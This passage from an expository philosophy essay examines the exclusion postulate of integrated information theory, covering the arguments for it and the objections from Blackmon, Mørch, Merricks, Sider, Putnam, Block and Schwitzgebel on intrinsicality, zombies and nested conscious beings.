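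Mørch defended the axioms in an online exchange, *Symposium on Bayne, “On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness”*. Mørch argued that an axiom can be self-evident on introspection even if philosophers reject it for other reasons, such as a wish to fit consciousness into physical science. People can also misjudge their own experience. If an axiom leads to a postulate and brain research then confirms the postulate, that supports the axiom too. Bayne replied that introspection might reveal what human experience must be like, but hardly what all possible experience must be like.

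This reply matters because IIT applies its postulates to everything, including single logic gates. Still, it seems reasonable to grant for the sake of argument that human experience has a definite border, and the more serious gaps come later.

### From a definite experience to a definite substrate

IIT identifies an experience with the cause–effect structure of its substrate, so a definite experience requires a definite structure and therefore a definite set of units. Without that identity, the inference is less certain. One neuron more or less might make no difference to an experience, in which case a definite experience could have a substrate with no definite boundary. Mørch nevertheless regards this step as fairly straightforward, and most of the criticism concerns other steps.

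Bayne asks what sort of inference leads from the axioms to the postulates. Proponents have written of "translating" the axioms or "deriving" postulates from them, which suggests deduction. Bayne thinks it more plausible to read the step as an inference to the best explanation, like concluding from wet streets that it rained last night. Such an inference depends on outside knowledge and on comparison with other explanations, such as a street-cleaning lorry. Bayne found no such comparison in the IIT literature.

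Proponents now accept something close to this reading. The wiki page *axioms and postulates* explains that the postulates are called that because IIT postulates them on the basis of what we know about experience. Tononi and Boly describe the whole set of axioms, postulates and principles as the result of looking for a good explanation. That makes the missing comparison more pressing, because there is an obvious competitor, the hypothesis that every experience has a definite substrate and some of these substrates overlap. This would explain why each experience is definite just as well as the exclusion postulate does.

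In the symposium, the philosopher Colin Klein proposed a way to keep the axioms without claiming that they are self-evident. Euclid's postulates seemed obviously true of space until mathematicians found other consistent geometries and physicists found that one of these describes spacetime better. We can still use Euclid's postulates to define a kind of system, and then ask which real things resemble it. IIT's axioms and postulates could likewise define a model of consciousness. IIT with exclusion and IIT without it would then be two models, and neither would be favored at the outset. Bayne replied that we would need a way to choose between them, and that it is unclear what data a model of consciousness should be judged against.

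### A border inside a border

The best-known objection to the argument is that a definite border does not rule out a second definite border inside it. Mørch credits the point to the philosopher David Chalmers, who made it in 2015, and illustrates it with two drawings. One shows a system with a blurred outer edge, so there is no fact about where it ends. The axiom excludes this case when it is carried over to substrates. The other shows a sharp circle with a smaller sharp circle inside it, which the axiom does not exclude because neither circle is vague.

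The same holds for the three-unit network in which the pair aB outscores the trio aBC. Suppose that both are conscious. C is then definitely outside the substrate of one experience and definitely inside the substrate of the other. Whether C belongs to "the" substrate has no single answer because there are two substrates, each with a definite boundary. Each subject could introspect and correctly conclude that its own experience contains all that it contains.

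Proponents of IIT sometimes describe overlap as a "superposition" of experiences, which makes it sound like a blur. The 2014 axiom encouraged this by claiming that at any given time there is only one experience with its full content, instead of several partial experiences superposed. Introspection may support this claim if it means that nobody has several partial experiences in place of a single full one. The claim comes much closer to the exclusion postulate if it means that no part of the brain has a further experience of its own, but introspection cannot support that reading, because a person has no introspective access to the experiences of another subject, even one that shares the same neurons. Tononi and Boly's wording of the axiom, "it is this whole", drops the claim that there is only one experience, which makes the axiom easier to defend but widens the gap between it and the postulate.

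Cerullo (2015) makes a version of this complaint in *The Problem with Phi*. He accepts that each of us may have only one experience at a time, but argues that Tononi extends this fact beyond what it means in the study of experience. (Cerullo mainly criticizes a separate principle he calls "information exclusion", the idea that consciousness comes from ruling out alternatives.) Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, is more sympathetic to IIT and hopes to repair it, but also finds the relation between the exclusion axiom and the exclusion postulate unclear. Mørch lists a 2021 paper by Merker, Williford and Rudrauf, *The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness: A Case of Mistaken Identity*, among the works that call the ban poorly supported and would drop it.

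Cerullo adds that the exclusion axiom seems untestable, because we could never know whether we were part of another conscious entity. This objection applies better to the postulate, since the axiom concerns only one's own experience. But the postulate implies that the substrate of a person's experience is a maximum of φs, and research on which brain areas support reported experience bears on that claim. Such research concerns the subject that gives the reports, however, so it leaves open whether some smaller or larger system that cannot report also has an experience.

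This also limits how far brain research can support the axioms in the way Mørch proposed. Cerullo invents a deliberately trivial rival theory, on which consciousness is the amount of information that travels in feedback loops, and argues that it makes the same predictions as IIT about the cerebellum and about patients with divided brain hemispheres. Cerullo's point is that these predictions are too easy to produce. If they cannot distinguish IIT from a trivial theory, they are unlikely to distinguish IIT with exclusion from IIT without it.

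However, other theories of consciousness also face the problem of untestability. In *The Integrated Information Theory (IIT)*, a talk abstract published by the University of Oslo, Mørch argues that rival theories must also take a position on whether conscious systems can overlap, and that they seem to have no firmer basis for accepting or rejecting overlap. A global workspace theorist who counts one subject per head implicitly makes the same kind of assumption.

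Cerullo also repeats the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's charge that exclusion looks like an ad hoc repair. Without it, IIT would imply that far too many things are conscious, including the United States. According to Mørch, nearly every system with interacting parts would be at least a little conscious, from molecules and neurons to the whole body, society and the galaxy. The full ban came late, which fits the charge, but a repair can still be correct. The question is whether anything supports it besides the unwelcome results it prevents.

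Tononi and Boly use exclusion to answer the complaint that IIT implies consciousness is everywhere. They reason that if each person is conscious, then groups and societies are not. But they cannot rely too much on how odd the alternative seems. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that IIT implies large, simple grids of logic gates would be highly conscious, proponents answered that even widely shared intuitions may be a poor guide to what is conscious. If intuition is not evidence against conscious grids, it is hard to see why it should be strong evidence against conscious neurons inside conscious brains.

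### Fewer subjects, but not fewer kinds

Tononi and Koch also appeal to Occam's razor, the rule that one should not posit more things than necessary. In a passage that Mørch quotes, they argue that it is simpler to posit one cause–effect structure over a system, the most irreducible one, than many overlapping structures that would make no further difference.

Exclusion greatly reduces the number of subjects a network can hold. A network of 20 units could otherwise hold more than a million, one for every set of units with a positive φs. Exclusion limits it to at most 20, because each subject must have at least one unit to itself.

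Mørch replies that a part is not a separate thing from the whole that contains it. A table's legs, for example, are not four additional pieces of furniture. The whole may depend on its parts for its existence, or it may guarantee that they exist, and either would be a good reason to posit them. So positing parts does not violate Occam's razor as positing unrelated extra objects would.

IIT's defenders could answer that everyone agrees the part exists, but that attributing an experience to it might add something further. Whether it does depends on what an experience is. If an experience is a certain kind of causal structure, and the part has a structure of that kind, then attributing an experience to the part adds nothing further. IIT's own identity claim supports this view. A theorist who then denies the part an experience needs an additional rule, exclusion, so the theory reduces the number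 of subjects by adding a rule.

In discussing subjects, Mørch distinguishes two sorts of parsimony. A theory is qualitatively parsimonious if it posits few kinds of thing, and quantitatively parsimonious if it posits few things of each kind. Exclusion reduces only the number of subjects. Without it, IIT would posit the same kinds of thing, systems with causal structures and experiences, but more of them. Quantitative parsimony usually matters less. Astronomers, for example, do not prefer a theory because it posits fewer stars. IIT's proponents do not seem to value it much either, since they accept many minute complexes outside the main one.

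According to Mørch, the appeal to parsimony would be stronger on the substantive view, which holds that a subject is a separate thing from the experiences it has. Each overlapping subject would then be an extra entity. But Tononi and Boly deny that an experience needs a separate entity to have it, so they cannot use this version of the argument.

The remark that overlapping structures would "make no further difference" is also doubtful. The trio aBC has a positive φs, so by IIT's own measure it makes a difference as a whole. Part of that difference involves C, which the structure of aB does not include.

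### Counting the same causes twice

Proponents have also defended exclusion as a way to avoid counting causes and effects twice. The connection between a and B contributes to the φs of both aB and aBC. If both systems exist, the causal power of that connection seems to count toward the existence of each.

The worry resembles an argument by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim about mental causes. Suppose that a decision causes an arm to move, and that some event in the brain is enough to cause the same movement. It would be strange if every such movement had two complete and independent causes. Kim concluded that, unless the decision is identical to a physical event, it does not cause the movement.

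The parallel is loose, however. Kim's argument concerns two complete causes of the same effect, but IIT assigns aB and aBC effects that only overlap. The effect of aB is a next state of a and B, and the effect of aBC is a next state of all three units. We also do not normally think that a whole and its part compete to be the cause. When a cyclist pushes a pedal, the cyclist's leg pushes it too, and nobody infers that one of them does nothing. Even if aB and aBC did compete, we would need a further reason to say that the one with the higher φs wins, because Kim's argument does not use scores to choose between causes.

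Double counting is a mistake when calculating a total. Adding the population of Paris to the population of France gives a meaningless sum, but the error lies only in the addition, since Paris and France both have inhabitants. Adding up φs over all overlapping systems in a brain would be the same error. It does not follow that only one of the systems has a φs, or that only one is conscious.

Tononi and Boly go further and propose a principle of "no free existence", according to which one unit can support the causal power of only one conscious entity. They derive it from the principles of maximal existence, sufficient reason (here the demand for a reason why one entity exists and not another), and the identity of indiscernibles (things with all the same properties are the same thing).

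The derivation may not add anything to the principle of maximal existence. The pair aB and the trio aBC have different units and different scores, so the identity of indiscernibles does not merge them. The principle of sufficient reason requires an explanation if only one of them exists, but if both exist, there is no such choice to explain. The conclusion that a unit can belong to only one entity therefore rests on maximal existence.

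Tononi and Boly compare maximal existence to the principle of least action in physics, and no free existence to conservation laws. But φs doesn't behave like a conserved quantity. A joule of energy in one battery can't also be in another, whereas the connection between a and B enters the calculation for both systems at full strength. Removing either system from the list of candidates wouldn't change the other's φs.

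### What exists the most

The case for exclusion therefore depends mostly on the principle of maximal existence. Tononi and Boly invoke it "whenever there is a choice among multiple possibilities", and they use it to select a system's cause and effect states as well as the system itself. The choice of states has some independent motivation, because IIT holds that each experience is one specific experience. The principle can also select one of several overlapping systems, but there is a choice to make only if at most one of them can be conscious, which is what the argument is supposed to establish.

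The companion principle of minimal existence has a clearer rationale. A chain is no stronger than its weakest link, and it makes sense that a system is no more integrated than it is across its weakest cut. No similar everyday analogy supports maximal existence. The strongest of several chains does not stop the others from being chains, even if they share a link with it.

Physicists accept the principle of least action because they can derive equations of motion from it and check them against measurements. IIT's proponents can cite evidence about where in the brain the main complex lies, but that evidence again concerns only the subject that reports, so it does not similarly support the claim that the excluded systems have no experience.

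Many philosophers think that existence does not come in degrees, and that a pebble exists just as fully as a galaxy. IIT avoids a direct conflict by defining physical existence as cause–effect power, which does come in degrees. But having less of something is different from having none of it. Tononi and Boly compare the faint consciousness of tiny complexes to a temperature of −270 °C, which is hardly warm but still above absolute zero. A hallway at 15 °C does not fall to absolute zero just because the room next to it is at 20 °C. Yet under exclusion, aBC is not conscious at all because aB scores slightly higher, while the pair GH in the eight-unit network counts as conscious with about half the φs of aBC.

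A note in Tononi and Boly's paper softens the claim about existence. They call experience "genuine" existence for lack of a better word, and add that extrinsic existence is not spurious or fake. An excluded system would then lack only intrinsic existence, which IIT equates with consciousness. This makes the principle that "what exists is what exists the most" easier to accept as a statement about what exists, but nearly useless as an argument. It now means only that, among overlapping candidates, just the one with the most intrinsic existence is conscious. This restates the exclusion postulate without yet specifying how to measure intrinsic existence.

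Selecting between systems by φs raises a further difficulty. Tononi and Boly equate the quantity of consciousness, which Φ measures, with the degree of intrinsic existence. But the system with the higher φs can have the lower Φ, as in the example of the six-unit ring. By Tononi and Boly's account, the system that exists less would then exclude the one that exists more.

IIT's defenders can reply that a set of units must qualify as one thing before we can unfold its structure and ask how much of it there is, and that φs measures how well the set qualifies. This is a fair reason to use φs to decide whether a set of units is one system. But both competing systems have a positive φs, so both pass that test. The reply does not explain why the system that is harder to cut should count as existing more.

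Tononi and Boly write that it should be possible to demonstrate that maximal φs uniquely satisfies the integration and exclusion postulates, but they do not give a proof. A proof would show anyone who already accepts exclusion that φs is the right measure. It would not give a critic who thinks that aB and aBC could both be conscious any new reason to accept exclusion.

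## Whether exclusion makes consciousness depend on surroundings

A separate objection aims to show that the exclusion postulate is false, not just that the argument for it has gaps. Under exclusion, a system can gain or lose its experience because of changes elsewhere that have no effect on it, and many philosophers think this is impossible. Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, counts this among the most serious philosophical problems for IIT. If the objection succeeds, consciousness and maximal integrated information cannot be the same thing, whereas doubts about the axioms would still leave the theory with its evidence from brain research.

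### Being tall and being the tallest

An intrinsic property is one that any exact duplicate of a thing would share, whatever surrounds the duplicate. A person's mass is intrinsic, but their location is extrinsic, because a duplicate could be somewhere else. The duplicate test comes from the philosopher David Lewis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties*, Lewis also said, more loosely, that a thing has its intrinsic properties solely because of the way it is.

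A person's height is intrinsic, but being the tallest in the room depends on who else is there. If someone taller walks in, the person who was tallest no longer is, even though their height hasn't changed and the two may never meet. Having the most of anything likewise depends on a comparison with other things, so it can change when only those things do.

Consciousness depends on surroundings in at least one way, since people soon pass out in a room without oxygen. Mørch points out that this dependence is causal, because the lack of oxygen damages the brain and the damage ends the experience. If a miracle kept the brain exactly as it was without oxygen, we would expect the experience to continue.

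Exclusion involves a comparison of the same kind because, ties aside, a complex must have more integrated information than every system that overlaps it. Some of these overlapping systems are parts of the complex, and they cause no special difficulty because a duplicate of the complex would have duplicate parts. But all the others include units outside the complex.

### The same system in two places

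Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, turns this observation into what he calls a placement argument:

1. S is part of a larger system, T, and receives signals from the rest of T. T is more integrated than any system that overlaps it, so T is conscious and, by exclusion, S is not.
2. S* is an exact physical duplicate of S in a different place. It receives the same signals at the same times, but they come from simple devices that play back a fixed sequence.
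3. No system that overlaps S* is more integrated than S*, so S* is conscious.
4. S and S* are physically identical, but only S* is conscious. Under IIT, therefore, consciousness is not intrinsic.

The playback devices make S and S* go through the same states for as long as the recordings last. Without them, the states of the two systems would soon diverge as different things happened to each.

Fallon and Blackmon (2021) give a version with logic gates in *IIT’s Scientific Counter-Revolution*. In one of Tononi's examples, a network of five gates, A to E, contains the complex ABC. The pair AB has no experience because it lies inside ABC. A duplicate pair, AB*, would be conscious if it received the same signals from independent units and overlapped with nothing more integrated. These papers measure integration with Φ, which IIT used at the time to select complexes, but the argument works the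 same way with φs.

Blackmon stipulates the third step, and IIT's procedure makes it easy to satisfy. The playback devices receive nothing from S*, so cutting their inputs makes no difference, and any system that combines them with S* has a φs of zero. A part of S* might have a higher φs than S*. That part would then be conscious, while its counterpart in S would not be, because it, like S, lies inside T. The argument therefore works for any complex that contains a smaller system with some integration of its own.

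### Duplicates without experience

In philosophy, a "zombie" is a being that is physically identical to a conscious one but has no experience. Philosophers usually ask only whether zombies are conceivable, as part of an argument that physical facts do not fully explain consciousness. Blackmon argues that under IIT zombies are physically possible and probably real. The theory attributes experience to very simple systems, and some of these probably have exact duplicates inside more integrated ones. In principle, neuroscientists could also turn a person into a zombie by building a more integrated system around the conscious part of the person's brain, while still sending that part the signals it would have received anyway.

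In 2014, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi had already accepted a milder kind of "zombie", a feed-forward network that produces the same outputs as a conscious system but works differently inside. A difference in consciousness is much less surprising between two machines with different inner workings than between two that are physically identical.

The other consequences Blackmon draws concern knowledge. Suppose people can tell by introspection that they are conscious. Anyone who also knew that IIT was true could then infer, without looking, that the conscious part of their brain does not lie inside any more integrated system, however far that system might extend. Blackmon presents this as knowledge of the outside world gained by introspection. The inference also needs IIT as a premise, and it is normal to learn something new by combining a theory with an observation. But this case is odd because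 no signal from the surroundings has reached the observer. People can learn about the weather from a thermometer only because the air has warmed or cooled it.

A zombie duplicate would go through the same physical process of introspection and reach the same conclusion about its surroundings, but the conclusion would be false. This is awkward for a theory that starts from the certainty of one's own experience, although its defenders could say that the certainty lies in the experience itself rather than in the process that leads to a report.

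Blackmon also uses the duplicates to argue against the claim that exclusion is parsimonious. Exclusion reduces the number of subjects, but it also means that every physical description of an integrated system could fit two kinds of thing, one conscious and one not. If overlapping systems can both be conscious, S and S* belong to the same kind.

### Houses, rocks and conscious beings

Metaphysicians had discussed a similar puzzle before anyone applied it to IIT. Merricks (1998), in *Against the Doctrine of Microphysical Supervenience*, imagines a woman who loses a finger while all her other atoms stay, for an instant, exactly as they were. Those atoms make up a conscious being after the accident. Just before it, they had the same arrangement and made up all of her except the finger. If the arrangement of atoms determines whether something is conscious, this large part of her was conscious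 too, so there were two conscious beings, the woman and the part. The same reasoning applies to all of her except a tooth or a toe, so there would have been a great many conscious beings.

Merricks takes it as obvious that there was only one conscious being. He also regards consciousness as intrinsic, because a conscious being could be the only thing that exists. He concludes that the arrangement of a thing's atoms does not determine whether they form a conscious being.

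In *Maximality and Intrinsic Properties*, Sider (2001) rejects the premise that consciousness is intrinsic. He calls a property maximal if, roughly, large parts of a thing with the property lack it. For example, all of a house except one window is not a second house, but it would have been a house if the window had never existed. Whether something is a house therefore depends partly on what is attached to it. The same holds for cats, tables and rocks. Merricks's reason for thinking consciousness intrinsic would wrongly make being a rock intrinsic too, since a rock could also be the only thing in existence.

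Sider (2003), in *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, argues that being conscious works the same way. The woman without her finger has a working brain and behaves as the whole woman does. The only reason we don't count her as a second conscious being is that she is part of a slightly larger one. Sider explains this by the practical needs of counting and referring, since it would be inconvenient if every pointing gesture picked out thousands of rocks or people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a strong argument against theories that rely on the intuition that some everyday property is intrinsic.

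But Sider agrees with Merricks that one atom could not make the difference between a full human experience and the consciousness of a doorknob. He therefore calls a thing "conscious*" if it meets every requirement for consciousness except possibly maximality. The woman and her large parts are conscious*, as are both S and S* in Blackmon's argument. The large parts fail to be conscious only on what Sider calls a technicality.

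Merricks (2003), in *Maximality and Consciousness*, replies that this changes only the words. If being merely conscious* feels no different from being conscious, many beings with full mental lives are still sitting in the chair, which Merricks also finds morally absurd. People could not tell by introspection whether they were conscious or merely conscious*.

Merricks's reply seems right about what Sider's view implies, and this makes the view a poor model for IIT. Sider can treat consciousness as extrinsic without much difficulty because the systems he excludes lack only the label "conscious", whereas under IIT excluded systems have no experience. A defender of exclusion who used Sider's reply would have to accept overlapping experiences and rule out only one way of counting them. Schwitzgebel and Nelson's definition of a subject as a maximal bundle of experiences is a similar convention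 about counting, but exclusion is a claim about which experiences occur.

### Mørch's trilemma

Mørch argues that the difficulty is not special to IIT. Almost any theory of consciousness has to give up one of three claims:

1. Consciousness is intrinsic.
2. Conscious systems do not overlap with other conscious systems.
3. More fundamental properties constitute consciousness, so it is nothing over and above them.

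Global workspace theory illustrates the conflict. A set of neurons that works as a global workspace would almost certainly still work as one if it lost one neuron. If being a workspace constitutes consciousness, and consciousness is intrinsic, then the set with that neuron and the set without it are two overlapping conscious systems. To avoid this result, a theorist could count only the largest workspace as conscious, but then whether a system is conscious depends on what lies next to it. The alternative is to deny that being a workspace constitutes consciousness.

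Mørch considers two ways to stop consciousness from depending on surroundings. A theory could tie consciousness to a workspace of one exact size, but conscious brains vary too much for that. It could also choose the smallest workspace, meaning one that contains no other workspace, since this depends only on a system's own parts. Mørch objects that a child's consciousness grows with its brain, whereas the smallest workspace would just become part of ever larger ones. The rule also excludes less than Mørch assumes, because two workspaces, AB and BC, could each contain no smaller workspace and still overlap at B.

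#### Giving up intrinsicality

IIT with exclusion gives up the first claim. The drawback is that a system's consciousness can then depend on very remote events. In Mørch's most extreme example, brains linked in an enormous grid all lose consciousness when someone connects one more brain far away. Mørch suggests that this seems worse than it is because people confuse two kinds of dependence. It would be strange if the last brain immediately affected the others across a great distance, but nobody finds it strange that the tallest person in a very large hall stops being the tallest when someone taller enters at the far end.

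The comparison with being the tallest removes one source of discomfort but leaves another. Being the tallest is a fact about how people compare, and someone who loses that position loses nothing else. Under exclusion, a system could lose all experience because of how it compares with another, which is a much greater change. Exclusion also needs an extra rule about ties, which is a further drawback.

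#### Giving up the ban on overlap

The drawback of dropping exclusion is that it allows the vast number of overlapping subjects that the postulate rules out. Blackmon recommends accepting the overlap, and also cites medical cases in which people notice that they have lost an ability. He adds that physicists assign volume, energy and charge to both a thing and its parts, without choosing only one of them to have the property.

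But dropping exclusion would not make consciousness intrinsic, because a system's integration depends on its background. Suppose B copies A, and A turns on if either B or a switch, C, is on. The switch stays wherever someone sets it. While C is off, A and B copy each other, like P and Q in the earlier example, and have a φs of 2 ibits. While C is on, A turns on regardless of B. The connection from B to A then makes no difference, so cutting it changes nothing, and φs is zero. If A and B are both on, they stay on whether C is on or off, so turning C on removes all their integration without changing the state of either unit.

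Tononi confirmed to Mørch that Φ itself can change with a system's surroundings. According to Mørch, this problem does not obviously arise for other theories, so someone who accepts overlap in order to keep consciousness intrinsic has a reason to prefer one of IIT's rivals. Blackmon compares Φ to weight, which depends on the gravitational field around an object. He suggests looking for the equivalent of mass, a property of the system that determines its Φ in any surroundings. Finding such a property would not settle whether it is consciousness.

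#### Giving up constitution

A theorist can keep the first two claims by holding that maximal integration causes consciousness without constituting it. An intrinsic property can have an extrinsic cause. A metal bar gets hot because it is in an oven, but its temperature is still intrinsic.

The usual form of this view is dualism, on which consciousness is non-physical. Kim's argument about mental causes threatens to leave such a consciousness with no effects of its own. Mørch prefers a version of Russellian monism. On this view, physics describes only the structure and behavior of matter, and what has that structure is experience, or something simpler from which experience arises. When a system reaches maximal integration, a law of nature makes the simple experiences of its parts fuse into one. The separate experiences disappear, and the new one replaces them as what underlies the physical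 structure, so it has effects.

This view requires fundamental laws of fusion that physicists could not detect, and it requires that experience or something like it exist throughout nature. Mørch thinks IIT can accept this more easily than other theories because it already attributes some experience to very simple things. However, IIT's proponents would have to abandon their claim that an experience is identical to a cause–effect structure. The dependence on remote events also becomes harder to defend. As Mørch acknowledges, fusion is a causal process, so the comparison with the tallest person no longer clearly applies.

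### Whether an outside trigger is enough

Blackmon objects that Mørch's proposal does not answer the placement argument. Even if maximal integration only causes consciousness, S still lacks experience and its physical duplicate S* still has it. Mørch defines an intrinsic property as one that other things do not help to constitute, and this definition allows other kinds of dependence, including dependence on a mere comparison. Blackmon thinks the intuition that consciousness is intrinsic rules out those kinds of dependence as well.

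The objection only partly succeeds. Blackmon tests whether *physical* duplicates share a property, but Lewis's test concerns perfect duplicates, which share all their fundamental properties. If consciousness is itself fundamental, or involves a fundamental change such as fusion, then S and S* are not perfect duplicates, because one has a fundamental property that the other lacks. Mørch's view can therefore count consciousness as intrinsic in Lewis's full sense. Sider concedes that Merricks could give the same reply. *Living without microphysical supervenience* (2021) also accepts Merricks's argument as plausible, but warns that it may leave differences in consciousness between material things inexplicable.

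Blackmon's objection survives in part, because the strange consequences remain. There would still be physical zombies, and people could still infer things about their surroundings from the fact that they are conscious. An oven heats a bar by transferring energy to it, but nothing needs to pass between S and the rest of the universe for the law of fusion to apply to one and not the other.

### IIT's possible replies

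IIT's notion of "intrinsic" is not the standard philosophical one. *Only consciousness truly exists?* (Cea, Negro and Signorelli, 2024) cites the IIT wiki for this reply, from its FAQ entry on how the notion relates to Lewis's. In IIT's sense, an experience is intrinsic because it exists for itself, and its substrate must have causal power over itself. *Intrinsicality* (Tononi, 2024) explains that one must assess this power from the system's perspective, not an outside observer's.

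This reply answers a charge of self-contradiction. The intrinsicality axiom does not state that duplicates must be alike in consciousness, so IIT can deny that they must be. Fallon and Blackmon accept this. But the reply does not explain why S and S* should differ. It may make the difference harder to explain, because exclusion relies on a comparison that includes units outside the system. If S* exists for itself because of its power over itself, and S has the same power over itself, it is unclear why S does not exist for itself.

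Consciousness still depends on surroundings even though IIT treats outside units as background. A defender could instead cite this treatment to suggest that φs already isolates what belongs to the system, but the background affects the score, as the example with the switch shows, and IIT still compares the candidates after scoring them. S and S* therefore differ in consciousness even when their backgrounds match and they have the same score. If their backgrounds differ enough to change the scores, consciousness depends on surroundings for a second reason.

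Cea and colleagues give an example in which both kinds of dependence matter. Units A and B excite each other, as do A and C. At first, the pair AB has a φs of 0.32 and AC has 0.28, so AB is the complex. The researchers then turn C on and connect it to itself, leaving A, B and the connections between them unchanged. AC rises to 0.30, AB falls to 0.29, and AC becomes the complex. Neither change in score would have been enough alone, since 0.32 is more than 0.30 and 0.29 is more than 0.28. AB loses its experience because AC's score rose and because its own score, which depends on C, fell.

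Fallon and Blackmon think IIT's most likely reply is more radical. According to IIT, a system does not truly exist if it overlaps with one that has more integrated information. The pair AB inside the complex ABC would then not be a zombie, because AB would not exist. This fits the theory's claims about extrinsic entities, but it is hard to say what existence requires. If a thing must have something else to interact with, the universe as a whole does not exist, and neither would an electron alone in it. If the capacity to interact is enough, AB seems to exist. Fallon and Blackmon suggest that IIT could accept that the universe exists only extrinsically, for conscious observers, which would make IIT far more revolutionary than most neuroscientists expect.

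Cea and colleagues raise a related worry with an example in which C has a φs of zero on its own, and so does not truly exist at first, yet a change to C ends the existence of AB. IIT's defenders could reply that C consists of tiny complexes that do exist, but Cea and colleagues doubt that indivisible units could be complexes, because the theory measures integration by dividing a system into parts. Defenders could also reply that the system that excludes AB, in this case AC, is always a complex itself and therefore exists.

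Even if these replies work, denying that S exists would make existence in IIT depend on surroundings in the same way as consciousness. The units of S and those of S* have the same states and the same relations to one another, but only the units of S* would form a real system. Merricks argued similarly in 1998 that if all of the woman except her finger was not an object before the accident, then the arrangement of some atoms does not settle whether they form an object. A defender of exclusion can accept without contradiction that existence depends on surroundings, but needs better support for the principle of maximal existence to make this credible.

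## Conscious beings inside larger systems

People are parts of larger systems such as families, companies and nations. If such a system had units in common with its members' brains and became more integrated than those brains, the exclusion postulate would imply that the group is a subject and its members have no experience. The postulate is therefore an anti-nesting principle, a rule that a conscious being cannot have another conscious being as a part. Philosophers were debating such rules decades before IIT.

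### Putnam's bees

The philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced the best-known early version in 1967, while defending functionalism. On his view, a being can feel pain if its internal states have the right causal relations to one another, to its senses and to its behaviour. Neurons, vacuum tubes or even soul stuff could implement these relations equally well. Putnam added one exception, which was that a being that feels pain cannot consist of parts that can each feel pain in the same way. Schwitzgebel (2014) writes in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* that the only reason Putnam gave was to rule out "swarms of bees as single pain-feelers".

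A functionalist might otherwise have to accept that such a swarm feels pain, since it finds food, defends itself and chooses where to nest. But Putnam did not explain why a swarm could not feel pain, or why evolution could never produce one that did. The exception also fits badly with the rest of the theory. If it doesn't matter what a system is made of, it is unclear why it should matter whether some of its parts are conscious.

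A bare ban on nesting also leaves open which level is conscious. A reader commenting on Schwitzgebel's blog post *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle* (2015) pointed out that the ban allows either the citizens or the nation to be conscious. Schwitzgebel replied that we already know that individual people are conscious, so the nation must be unconscious. IIT decides by comparing the integrated information at each level, so the citizens would be unconscious if the nation had more than they did.

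### Block's nation and Block's tiny creatures

In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block published two thought experiments that bear on Putnam's exception. In one, the people of China communicate by radio in a network that works like a human brain and controls an artificial body. Block thought it absurd to say that this network has a mind of its own. Since the network has the causal relations that functionalism requires for a mind, he concluded that functionalism attributes minds to too many things. Putnam's exception would avoid this result, because the network consists of people who can feel pain.

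In the other thought experiment, a traveller settles in a part of the universe where tiny conscious creatures operate vehicles that behave exactly like elementary particles. As the traveller eats and breathes, the vehicles gradually replace the matter of the traveller's body, including the brain. The brain works as before, and the traveller describes pains and colours in the same way. Putnam's exception implies that the traveller is no longer conscious. Block took this to show that a plain ban on conscious parts is wrong.

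The two verdicts are consistent, but if both are right, the Chinese network lacks a mind for some reason other than having conscious parts. Block suggests that consciousness requires something like human biology. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves open which feature of neurons matters, and that an alien without neurons could behave as intelligently as we do.

In his later book *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel applies the case of the tiny creatures to IIT as well as to Putnam, and infers that a person would lose consciousness if even one creature took over a neuron's job. IIT doesn't imply this. If the person's main complex has a higher φs than the creature, the person stays conscious and the creature loses its experience, though it still operates its vehicle as before. If the creature has the higher φs, no system that contains it can be conscious. But IIT's procedure is then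 applied to the remaining units, and a brain without one neuron would probably still form a large complex. The person would lose all experience only if the creatures took over so many neurons that too little of the brain remained to form such a complex.

### Antheads and elections

Schwitzgebel gives a more vivid example of a being with conscious parts. *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* describes "Antarean antheads", imaginary aliens that look like woolly mammoths. Their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons, each a fraction of a millimetre across and with its own senses and nervous system. The antheads think about ten times more slowly than we do, but they learn our languages, hold political office and appreciate Shakespeare, even though no single insect knows who he is. Schwitzgebel argues that materialists, who think consciousness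 arises from the way matter is organised, should count the antheads as conscious. It would be strange to stop counting them as conscious after learning that each insect has a faint experience too.

Like a rabbit, the United States processes information, monitors itself and responds to threats, arguably with more sophistication. Schwitzgebel concludes that the United States is probably conscious if materialism is true, unless some principle rules this out. In early 2012 he had drawn the same conclusion from older versions of IIT, which did not fully ban overlap between conscious systems. When he learned that Tononi had added the exclusion postulate, he objected that it replaced one set of odd results with another.

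One of these results is that every voter would lose consciousness if people organised an election with a great many ballot measures so that the electorate became more integrated than any voter's brain. There must be an exact point at which this happens, because the electorate's level of integration either exceeds a brain's or does not. Schwitzgebel cites a note in a draft of Tononi and Koch's *Consciousness* in connection with this threshold. A single mail-in ballot could cause the voters to lose consciousness, even if their behaviour and the integration of each of their brains stayed the same.

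An ordinary election is a poor example of an integrated system, because votes go to the people who count them and almost nothing comes back to the voters until the polls close. A purely feed-forward system has a φs of zero. Schwitzgebel's example needs an electorate whose members keep responding to one another's votes, which is presumably why he stipulates the right organisation. An election lasts a day while brains work in fractions of a second, but this difference doesn't help IIT, because exclusion also applies between systems at different grains.

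Blackmon credits the science journalist John Horgan with the similar observation that conscious people would become zombies if they began to interact in a way that created a more integrated system. The people in Horgan's case start to behave differently when the larger system forms, unlike the physical duplicates in Blackmon's own argument. The change in their experience is still out of proportion to the change in their brains.

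Schwitzgebel stated the main worry in the title of a 2014 blog post, "Tononi's Exclusion Postulate Would Make Consciousness (Nearly) Irrelevant". After the decisive ballot, voters would still wince at a toothache and complain about it, because the same brain processes would produce the same movements. If all experience can disappear while this behavior continues, experience seems to have very little effect on what people do.

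IIT's proponents answer the charge of irrelevance by holding that only what exists intrinsically can cause anything. On this view, the voter's main complex would cause the complaint about the toothache before the threshold, and the electorate would cause it afterward. Consciousness would always be relevant, because only conscious systems would be causes. However, a dentist who wanted to predict the complaint would still have to look at the nerve and the brain, and could ignore the electorate.

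### Joining two brains

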